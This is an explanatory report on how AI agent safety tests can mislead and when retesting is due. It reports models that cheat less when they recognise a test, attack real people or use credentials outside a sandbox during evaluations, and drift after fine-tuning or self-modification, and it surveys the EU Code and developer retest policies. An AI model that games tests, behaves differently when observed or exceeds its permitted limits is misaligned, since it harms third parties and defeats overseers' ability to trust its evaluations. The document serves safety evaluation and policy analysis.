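To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, testers can vary what the model knows and keep the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that did this with a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse. Adding one line at the start, which said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. For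 the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experimenter calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used a single line, chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

The same post gives a reason to distrust low cheating rates on such tests. Across a benchmark of environments designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, a third as often as the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Much of its advantage on the benchmark may have come from recognizing that the environments were designed to tempt it.

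Safety tests can also make agents look less safe than they are in real use. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

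The two results conflict less than they first appear to. The line given to Fable 5.2 announced a test and mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to stating the test's purpose. The models also differ, and Fable 5.2 may respond to such hints in a way that OpenAI's six do not.

The 96 percent figure means that the test contains very little evidence about how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it doesn't consider whether it is being tested. It does not show that the model behaves worse in use than in tests. A model can consider whether a situation is a test without concluding that it is, and can reach that conclusion without acting differently. A sensible model might well consider the question in an artificial situation. Suppose the invoice agent had wondered about being tested in 96 percent of its 300 clean runs. The remaining 12 runs could rule out only failure rates above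 22 percent. This is the most pessimistic reading, since it ignores the other 288 runs. To justify counting them, the company would need a comparison like those by peralice or Hsu and Arnesen, done on its own agent.

### What testing can still rule out

Testing can never prove that an agent is safe, and some critics argue that passed tests mostly create false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues discuss a version of this view, in which a sufficiently advanced system would always find some clue that tells it whether it is being tested or used. They consider the evidence for this far from conclusive, and are equally unconvinced that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from reality.

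The critics are right that no number of clean runs can show that the failure rate is zero, but few companies need a test to show that. A company that can tolerate one forbidden payment per 100 invoices can rule out a higher rate with 300 clean runs on varied, realistic invoices, provided nobody is choosing invoices to cause trouble and the agent treats test invoices as it treats real ones. The table shows that a company that can tolerate only one failure in a million needs something other than testing, such as a barrier that makes the forbidden payment impossible.

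Failures are more conclusive than passes. A single forbidden payment disproves the claim that the agent never makes one, and the agent's suspicion that it was in a test does little to excuse it. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

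Success in a test of ability is just as conclusive, because an agent that gets a payment past the barrier is able to do so, whatever it inferred about the situation.

Since every kind of test has gaps, developers combine several. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test sets, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke failures, and explains where each falls short. Monitoring during use avoids relying on artificial tests, but it requires being able to see what the agent is doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

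Test recognition matters least for safeguards outside the policy. The company can test the barrier without the agent by sending it forbidden payments directly. If the barrier refuses 3,000 varied forbidden payments, it lets through at most about 0.1 percent of such payments, whether or not the agent suspects a test. This result doesn't cover new kinds of forbidden payment that an agent might invent.

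## Changes that make an earlier result out of date

The barrier that blocked 3,000 forbidden payments would very likely block the same 3,000 tomorrow. But within a few months the company may have retrained the invoice agent, switched to a newer model or connected the agent to a web browser, and fraudsters will have tried new tricks. Any of these changes can make the old result wrong, and no one will be able to tell from the old test record.

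The quality of the evidence depends on the kind of change. Researchers have run comparable tests before and after changes in surroundings, further training, new model versions and stronger attacks, and found large differences. A few experiments on agents that rewrite their own memory have had striking results, but mostly on models from 2025. The claim that such agents could gradually become impossible to correct rests almost entirely on argument.

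### New surroundings: the diabetes simulator

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training or testing and those in use. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how such shifts affect agents that advise simulated people with diabetes. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, but the patient may ignore this advice. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, and too little leaves it too high. The agent observes glucose readings, recent meals and the insulin still active in the body, but not how strongly the patient responds to insulin.

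The study covered 72 combinations of eight algorithms that train agents to keep to a cost limit, three kinds of patient (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one) and three age groups (children, adolescents and adults). In each combination, the agent trained on a single patient in one-day episodes. Kwon and colleagues then tested the agents without further training on nine unseen patients for each diabetes type, over seven days.

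The requirement was that glucose be between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre more than 80 percent of the time, and that a risk index, which rises when glucose is far too low or too high, stay below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
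| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on the training patient and broke both on the unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, never met the limits. CUP fell short on the unseen patients even though it had more than nine points to spare in training.

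The algorithms had worked as designed, but the average cost they limit depends on how the training patient's body handles insulin. A dose that brings this patient's blood sugar back into range can send a more sensitive patient's far below it.

The test was harsh. Kwon and colleagues deliberately trained on one patient because data on individual patients is scarce in practice, but a developer with more data would train on many. The test runs were also seven times as long as the training episodes, which may explain part of the drop. Still, seven different algorithms failed in the same way, which suggests the problem is that they all enforced the limit only on the training patient.

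### What the shield restored

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield without retraining the agents. The shield forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the doses an agent is most likely to recommend, and makes a dose much less likely if the forecast leaves the safe range. If glucose is already below 60, the shield recommends carbohydrates and blocks insulin. The forecasting model uses past readings to adapt to each patient.

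The gains were largest for type 2 patients with a pump, whose time in range rose by 14.2 points to 93 percent with PPO-Lag and by 13.5 points to 95 percent with CPO. For type 1 patients, the change ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 8 points. For type 2 patients without a pump, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 11.8 points, but glucose also varied more than before with three of the algorithms. Of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, only 2 met both limits on unseen patients without the shield, and 14 met them with it.

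The shield helped a great deal but still left ten combinations outside the limits. It did little for PCPO, because it can only choose among the doses that an agent is likely to propose. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made the results worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose so strongly that glucose fell too low, which led to a recommendation to eat, which raised glucose again.

The predictive shield has a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the surroundings too. Suppose the shield rejects every dose whose forecast falls below 70 + ε, and the forecast overestimates glucose by more than ε with a probability of at most α. Then, for any dose the shield accepts,

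P(glucose stays at or above 70 during the forecast period) ≥ 1 − α

The shield in the study used a threshold of 80, so ε is 10. The condition on forecast errors has to hold for the new patient, and Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress can make the forecasts wrong. The shield also only lowers the probability of a rejected dose, so one can occasionally get through. Testers of such a shield have to check the forecasts again whenever the patients change.

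Robots lose performance in new places as well. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a filter that checks before each command whether the robot could still stop in time. The robot navigated successfully 90 percent of the time in training and 61.4 percent of the time in surroundings the study labels "High-Shift". When training used a cruder estimate of how the filter alters the robot's commands, the High-Shift rate was 6.2 percent. These rates don't measure how many of the failures were dangerous.

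### Further training

Companies fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, usually to improve it at one job. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this could weaken a chat model's refusals of harmful requests even when all the examples were harmless. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment, a spread of bad behaviour, in models trained on insecure code. Jose and Stastny later tried to prevent it. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that the choice of harmless examples matters.

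Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give a much clearer measure of the effect in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table covers the main experiment, in which they trained seven of the models three times on each of five harmless datasets, using 1,600 examples each time.

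| Training data | Fine-tuned versions | Versions that complied at least 10 points more often |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 | 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 21 | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 21 | 15 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21 | 3 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 21 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7 percent of the harmful requests. The versions whose refusals weakened complied with 34 to 59 percent, and training all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set raised the figure to as much as 84 percent. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after only 200 training examples, out of an eventual 22.

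The pattern in the table does not justify skipping the test after training on narrow tasks. The three GSM8K failures were all versions of one model, OLMo-2-13B, and its users could not have predicted them from the mathematics problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after training on GSM8K, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost none with the same model and dataset. Differences in the training or the safety tests presumably explain the discrepancy. *RefusalGuard* also introduces a training method that preserved refusals much better, so the loss is not inevitable.

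Even copies of the same model, trained on the same data with different random seeds, differed by up to 26 points. In 4 of 40 model-dataset pairs, some copies crossed the 10-point threshold and others did not. A company therefore has to test the exact copy it will release.

Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size in the versions that refused less, compared with 87 percent in the rest.

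So the fine-tuned models still contained the information that a request was harmful, but they refused less often. If the company retrains the invoice agent and checks only whether it can still tell fraudulent invoices from genuine ones, the agent might get a perfect score and still pay the fraudulent invoices.

These studies are strong evidence that harmless training can weaken refusals in chat models of this size, but weaker evidence about other trained norms. They did not test whether an agent follows a company's payment rules, and asking a person about an odd invoice differs from refusing a stranger's harmful request. Further training can also strengthen norms, as it did when Anthropic trained Claude on advice about ethical dilemmas.

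### A new model version

A new version of a model can differ from the old one in its training data, reward and safety training all at once, so nobody can predict from the old result whether a safeguard has become better or worse.

In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment the model is supposed to stay inside, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used passwords, keys or files from outside in 39 percent of scenarios. The rate was 3.3 percent for the newer Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. Anyone relying on the Mythos 5 result would overestimate the newest model's rate about twelvefold. The figures don't separate the effect of better behaviour from that of recognising the test.

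OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend in a different test. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it simulated cybersecurity tasks and recorded whether it attacked systems outside the permitted limits, for example through software that those systems depend on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters that would normally block them, so the result reflects the model's own tendency, not the protection that users get. The pressure tests by Li and colleagues also showed no consistent trend from one version to the next.

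A single update can also change several safeguards in different directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the model's results on standard safety tests as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, came with revised filters that blocked fewer harmless requests and allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. A company that had relied on the filters to prevent such searches would have lost that protection through a deliberate change.

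In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, which had made it less certain. So an assessment can go out of date when people learn something new about how models behave, even if the assessed model has not changed.

### When the version name stays the same

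Companies usually access a language model through its developer's servers, and the developer can change the service without changing the model's name. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) looked for such changes in a small, mostly manual study. They ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models, from Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. The prompts asked for login functions, checks on user input, and output in fixed formats.

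The login and database functions mostly stayed stable between versions, but the formatted output changed. Sonnet 4 wrote one function in JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4.5 stopped too early with errors on some tasks. An overall score could have hidden these failures, because each affected only one kind of task.

One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe encoding the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change to the service. But identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so chance is also a plausible explanation. A function that fails in 20 percent of attempts has a 41 percent chance of passing four times in a row.

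There is better evidence that a service can change under the same name. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs that lowered the quality of Sonnet 4's answers in 2025, although the way customers reached the model had not changed. One of the bugs sent up to 16 percent of requests to the wrong place. They also cite a study of GPT-4 in which the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023.

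These examples concern quality and format more than safety, but a change in format can affect a safeguard. For example, a new version of the invoice agent might write twelve thousand euros as "12.000" where the old one wrote "12000". A badly written check might read this as twelve euros and let the payment through without approval.

### New tools and longer runs

A model can become more capable without any change to the model itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how the institute improved the software around a leading model by rewriting its instructions and giving it more tools, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best set-up reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the text processing that an unoptimised one needed. If an agent fails to get around a barrier in a test, that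 result therefore applies only to the tools it had at the time.

The invoice agent might be safe because the company checked every route by which it could move money. If the company then adds a browser, the agent has a route that the check didn't cover. The best way to measure how often agents misuse a new route would be to compare the same agent before and after it gets a new tool, but the available figures are less direct. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that build their own tools or take them from the internet. Agents based on leading models of the time created and reused tools with possible vulnerabilities in over 76 percent of cases, and failed to reject malicious outside tools nearly 93 percent of the time.

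The evidence on longer runs is mixed. Jiang and Tang's agents followed fewer rules on longer tasks, and a test of only ten periods would have missed most of the violations that Ling and colleagues found. But their control runs were just as long and had no violations, so length alone did not appear to cause them.

### Agents that change themselves

Some agents save notes about past tasks, write new tools or instructions for themselves, or train on their own attempts. Within a week, such an agent may differ from the version that passed the test.

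Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) generalise this point in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. A behavioural test measures an agent's current policy on a limited set of cases. It does not measure the procedure by which a self-modifying agent produces its next policy. That procedure depends on what the agent can represent, how it learns from feedback, which changes to itself it accepts, what it remembers and what it counts as success. If the agent can alter these, it could keep passing every test while corrections have less and less effect on it. Wang and colleagues therefore want safe agents to be "teachable" as well, meaning that they can still learn from new corrections after any permitted change.

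One objection to relying on an agent's willingness to learn is that fixed limits outside the agent are safer. Wang and colleagues accept that such limits are often the best immediate defence, but argue that they do not ensure that people can teach the agent something new when the rules change. For the invoice agent, the limit may still matter most, because a barrier the agent cannot edit will block payments to unapproved suppliers however the policy has changed. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that their own proposal, an automatic check on each self-modification, is of little use if the agent can rewrite the check.

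The experiment by Wang and colleagues offers little support for the larger claim. They trained a simple classifier either up to a fixed limit or well beyond it, then gave both versions the same correction. Accuracy before the correction was nearly the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent. The correction raised accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the version with less training and by 0.44 in the other. That difference is far smaller than the spread in each version's results (0.39 and 0.33 points). The classifier also could not modify itself. Wang and colleagues call the experiment a toy and present it as an illustration.

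The evidence that self-modification can invalidate an earlier test result is much stronger. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it found useful. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The model's parameters had not changed, so testing the model without the saved strategies would have missed the effect.

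Agents that trained on tasks they had generated themselves also became less safe. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of two such models every 10 steps over 200 training steps and found that it declined gradually. A computer-use agent began clicking on phishing websites after this kind of training, although it had avoided them before.

Saved experience can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. In 40 cases, the researchers gave agents records of past actions and the feedback on them. A customer-service agent whose records linked refunds to good ratings might offer a refund nobody had asked for. A medical agent whose records favoured reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the experiment shows what misleading experience can do but doesn't measure how often agents collect it.

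The invoice agent could make the same kind of mistake with a note such as "the manager always approves this supplier". The note may be true as an observation, but if the agent later treats it as permission, it will stop asking for approval. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of several hundred papers, describes this as a common way for agents to fail, in which information that was harmless in one role gains authority in another. Deleting the note may not repair the agent if it has already used the note to write a rule for itself. The survey found little research on whether a repaired agent remains safe once it starts adapting again.

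Adaptation can also make an agent safer. The diabetes shield worked on unseen patients because its forecasts adjusted to them, and Tomashevskiy's simulated cars collided least when the system kept updating their safety constraint. A changed policy may also behave much as it did before. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, 54 of the 138 fine-tuned versions stayed within 10 points of the original. An old test result can therefore reasonably predict how a changed agent will behave, but only a new test can confirm the prediction.

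### Better safeguards and better opponents

Safeguards against misuse have improved. AISI's testers looked for a general bypass, a way to make a model answer a wide range of harmful requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert bypassed the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, but the second took more than 7 hours and required a new method. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

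Companies had achieved this by adding layers of protection, including safety training and real-time conversation monitors, and by quickly fixing the bypasses that testers found. The comparison covers only two systems and one heavily defended subject, biological misuse. AISI found much less progress on other subjects and in some other systems. Its testers still found a general bypass in every system they examined.

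Newer or more capable models did not automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public contest, a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four leading models in July 2026 and found that the cost of a reliable bypass differed more than a hundredfold between them. A company that switches to another supplier's model of similar ability could therefore lose most of its protection against such attacks.

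The opponent can also improve while the safeguard stays the same. KataGo's defences held against old opponents but failed against new ones, and CAISI's new attacks hijacked an agent far more often than known attacks had. Language models are now capable attackers themselves. AISI's December 2025 report found that models struggled with attacks on simulated networks that required several steps in a row, but by the spring of 2026 a model could complete such an attack from start to finish. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts.

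*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest network AISI had built. According to AISI, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten it. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, so a well-monitored company could be harder to attack. But a company whose barrier stopped every attack by GPT-5.6 Sol in a test would have learned little about whether the barrier would stop GPT-6.2 Astra.

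## When rules and company policies call for a new test

A company that updates its agent every week can't repeat every test each time, so it has to set retest triggers in advance. A retest trigger is a date or event that makes a new test due. The AI Security Institute advises developers to plan regular reassessment, and several developers have written triggers into their own policies. The European Union has a voluntary code with more detailed triggers, and some US states have passed laws that overlap with it. All of these are meant for companies that develop large models, so the company that uses the invoice agent has to choose its own triggers, though it can borrow from the existing ones.

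### Dates, changes and incidents

The simplest trigger for a new test is a scheduled date. If the company retests the invoice agent every six months, it will eventually catch changes that nobody noticed, such as an unannounced update to the model or a new kind of fraud. But at 10,000 payments a year, a fault that appears at a random moment will affect an average of 2,500 payments, and as many as 5,000, before the next test.

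Testing whenever something changes avoids the wait, because the company can test the agent with a browser before any real payment depends on it. But this works only if somebody knows about the change and thinks it matters.

An incident can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for, but by then the money may be gone. A near miss can reveal one before any money is lost. If the barrier normally blocks one payment a month and then blocks five in a day, the company has a reason to retest before a forbidden payment goes out. A fraud at another company that uses the same model is also a reason to retest.

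Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates the case for fixed dates. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month lapse that the report disclosed, and adds that Anthropic downgraded its own verdict from February. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report must describe noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the safeguards described in the previous report. The schedule may not have uncovered the lapse, but it set a date by which Anthropic had to account for it.

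Incidents including cyberattacks by three Anthropic models during internal tests also contributed to the document's higher risk rating, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but most of the detail on how to do so is in the Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the Code is voluntary but has a legal advantage, because regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. Meta refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a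 separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law.

The retest triggers are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of the Code's three parts. The chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations does so. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code does not cover smaller harms, such as an agent paying one company's money to a fraudster.

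Signatories commit to two levels of testing. The first consists of lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, run at trigger points that each developer chooses and justifies. The trigger points can depend on time, the amount of training, the stage of development, who has access, or what tools the model can use. The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. If their results, an incident, or monitoring after release give cause for concern, the developer investigates further or carries out a full assessment.

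The full assessment is the second level. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before a model first goes on the market, and record the outcome in a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. It must assess the model again and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code gives five examples:

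1. A condition comes true that the developer had named in advance as one that would undermine its case.
2. The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting change materially, for example through further training, more tools or more computing power per task.
3. People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
4. A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
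5. New developments suggest that the assessment was materially wrong, for example because the tests turn out to be a poor guide to real behaviour.

The invoice company can easily adopt the first ground for a new test because it has already stated the assumptions behind its requirement, such as a correct supplier list. If it also writes down how it would find out that an assumption had failed, any such failure can trigger a new test.

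Developers have a "reasonable" time to update the report, but if they deliberately make a change that calls for an update, they must complete the full assessment before the changed model reaches the market. The assessment could take weeks, since the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation, though developers can reuse earlier results that still apply.

A date-based rule applies to each developer's most capable models on the market. The AI Office must receive an updated report on them at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies:

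- the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report;
- the developer will release a more capable model within a month; or
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk.

The first exception weakens the main advantage of a set date. A model can stay the same while attackers get better, as KataGo's new opponents did. The developer would still have to update its report if it had reason to think the assessment was wrong, but it would not have to check by a set date.

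The third exception has stricter conditions. The new model's scores on relevant ability tests must not be materially higher than the reference model's, and the developer must not know of any difference in tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A reference model that has not gone through a full assessment itself still qualifies if it was on the market before the Code was published, the developer knows it well enough, and nothing else suggests that its risks are unacceptable.

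### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Anthropic's policy schedules Risk Reports mainly by date. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on December 2. The company publishes a report every three to six months and explicitly does not tie it to model releases. Each report covers all publicly released models, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than previously covered models.

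Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research, and it then has 30 days to publish the analysis. Williams and Freund, commenting on an earlier version of the policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcome the coverage of internal models because a model can be dangerous before its release. In August 2026, according to SC Media, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

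OpenAI ties its tests more closely to releases. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring the most serious capabilities "during each covered deployment". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will publish its findings with every frontier model release. Because releases had become more frequent, it planned to rely on tests it could repeat quickly and to check them periodically against deeper investigations. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

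Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external release, though the company can exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, the company first checks for a material increase in capability, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. If it finds one, it requires another full assessment only if the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

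Anthropic's trigger for released models and Google DeepMind's rule for later versions both depend on increased capability. This makes sense for a danger such as help with building weapons, because a model that can't help is safe even if its safeguards fail. It works less well for trained norms. After Cao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmless examples, the models complied with many more harmful requests. That change would not necessarily raise their scores on a general benchmark, so a new version could be less safe than the old one without being more capable.

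### US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a rule about modified models. A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report no later than the release. Large developers must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their published frameworks. Those frameworks must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial.

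Under the law, large developers must also follow their frameworks, so how often they have to retest depends on what they have promised. A developer that has promised to retest after every round of training must do so. Williams and Freund mention that SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, but a developer can report without having run a new test.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

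An audit can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but that is not the same as running them again. Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, and specifies that the review covers procedures, not results. Reviewers could confirm that every report came out on time without learning whether the safeguards still work.

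Reporting incidents and retesting can also have different deadlines. The EU Code gives developers 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, but sets no fixed number of days for updating the Model Report afterwards, requiring only a "reasonable" time. A regulator could therefore learn about a failure weeks before anyone has tested the repair.

### A new prompt, a new tool and a new model

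Suppose a large developer makes the model behind the invoice agent and also sells the finished agent. One month the developer adds a sentence to the agent's standing instructions, asking it to avoid unnecessary delays. The next month it gives the agent a browser. In the third month it replaces the model but keeps the product's name.

| Change | EU Code | Anthropic's policy | Google DeepMind's framework |
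|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence in the instructions | Reassess only if the effect is material | Nothing until the next Risk Report | Unclear, because the rule covers new versions of a model |
| A browser | Reassess before release if the effect is material | Nothing specific to tools | Unclear, though tests should allow for likely tools |
| A new model under the old name | Full assessment before release, with some relief for a similarly safe model | Separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable | First a capability check, then a full assessment if needed |

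The table applies only if the model is large enough to fall under the rules and the change affects one of the risks they cover. The browser might give the agent a new way to move the company's money without affecting weapons risks. In that case the developer could comply with every rule in the table without testing the agent on any invoices.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In peralice's experiment, one added line sharply reduced Fable 5.2's cheating. A developer could reasonably call the sentence about delays minor, but a sentence that encourages speed could make an agent less willing to wait for approval. The Code also requires developers to include the standing instructions in the Model Report, so an edit can make the report inaccurate even if the edit does not require a new assessment.

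The Code is the most specific about the browser case, since it names additional tools as a possible reason for an update. Google DeepMind instead tries to test the model with tools and software that people are likely to add later. This can avoid a retest if Google DeepMind guesses the tools correctly, but the invoice agent's browser would also have access to the company's accounts, which the developer could not have tested in advance.

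The product's name makes no difference under these rules, but it can matter to the customer. If the developer considers the new model similar to the old one, it may have little to publish, and the invoice company may not find out about the replacement. The company could ask for notice of model changes in its contract, or run the same few test invoices every day to detect them. But Chishti and colleagues found that a single changed answer may be due to chance.

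### The burden of frequent testing

Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that one set was three days late because staff were improving the tests, and that the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

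This argument is reasonable, because a rushed test can miss an ability that a careful one would find. But the company making it has to pay for the tests, and the longer interval leaves more time for a problem to go unnoticed. The August Risk Report lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The separate analyses between reports cover part of this gap if Anthropic recognises the change.

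A rule that requires a full test after every change can require even more work. Suppose the developer makes 50 changes a year and a full test takes a team 20 working days. Testing every change would take 1,000 working days a year, which would occupy four teams full time.

A quick screening test reduces the number of full tests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one of the 50 changes is harmful, and that the quick test detects 80 percent of harmful changes but gives a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless ones. The developer would run about 3.3 full tests a year, which would take 65 working days. The quick test would miss one harmful change every five years on average, so the developer would still need dated tests and incident reports to find it.

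The Code's lighter evaluations and Google DeepMind's capability checks both work roughly like this. The 80 percent figure is the weak point, because a quick test can detect a problem only if it measures what went wrong. If a change weakens the agent's refusals but the quick test measures only general ability, the test might detect hardly any harmful changes, and the approach would look more efficient than it is.

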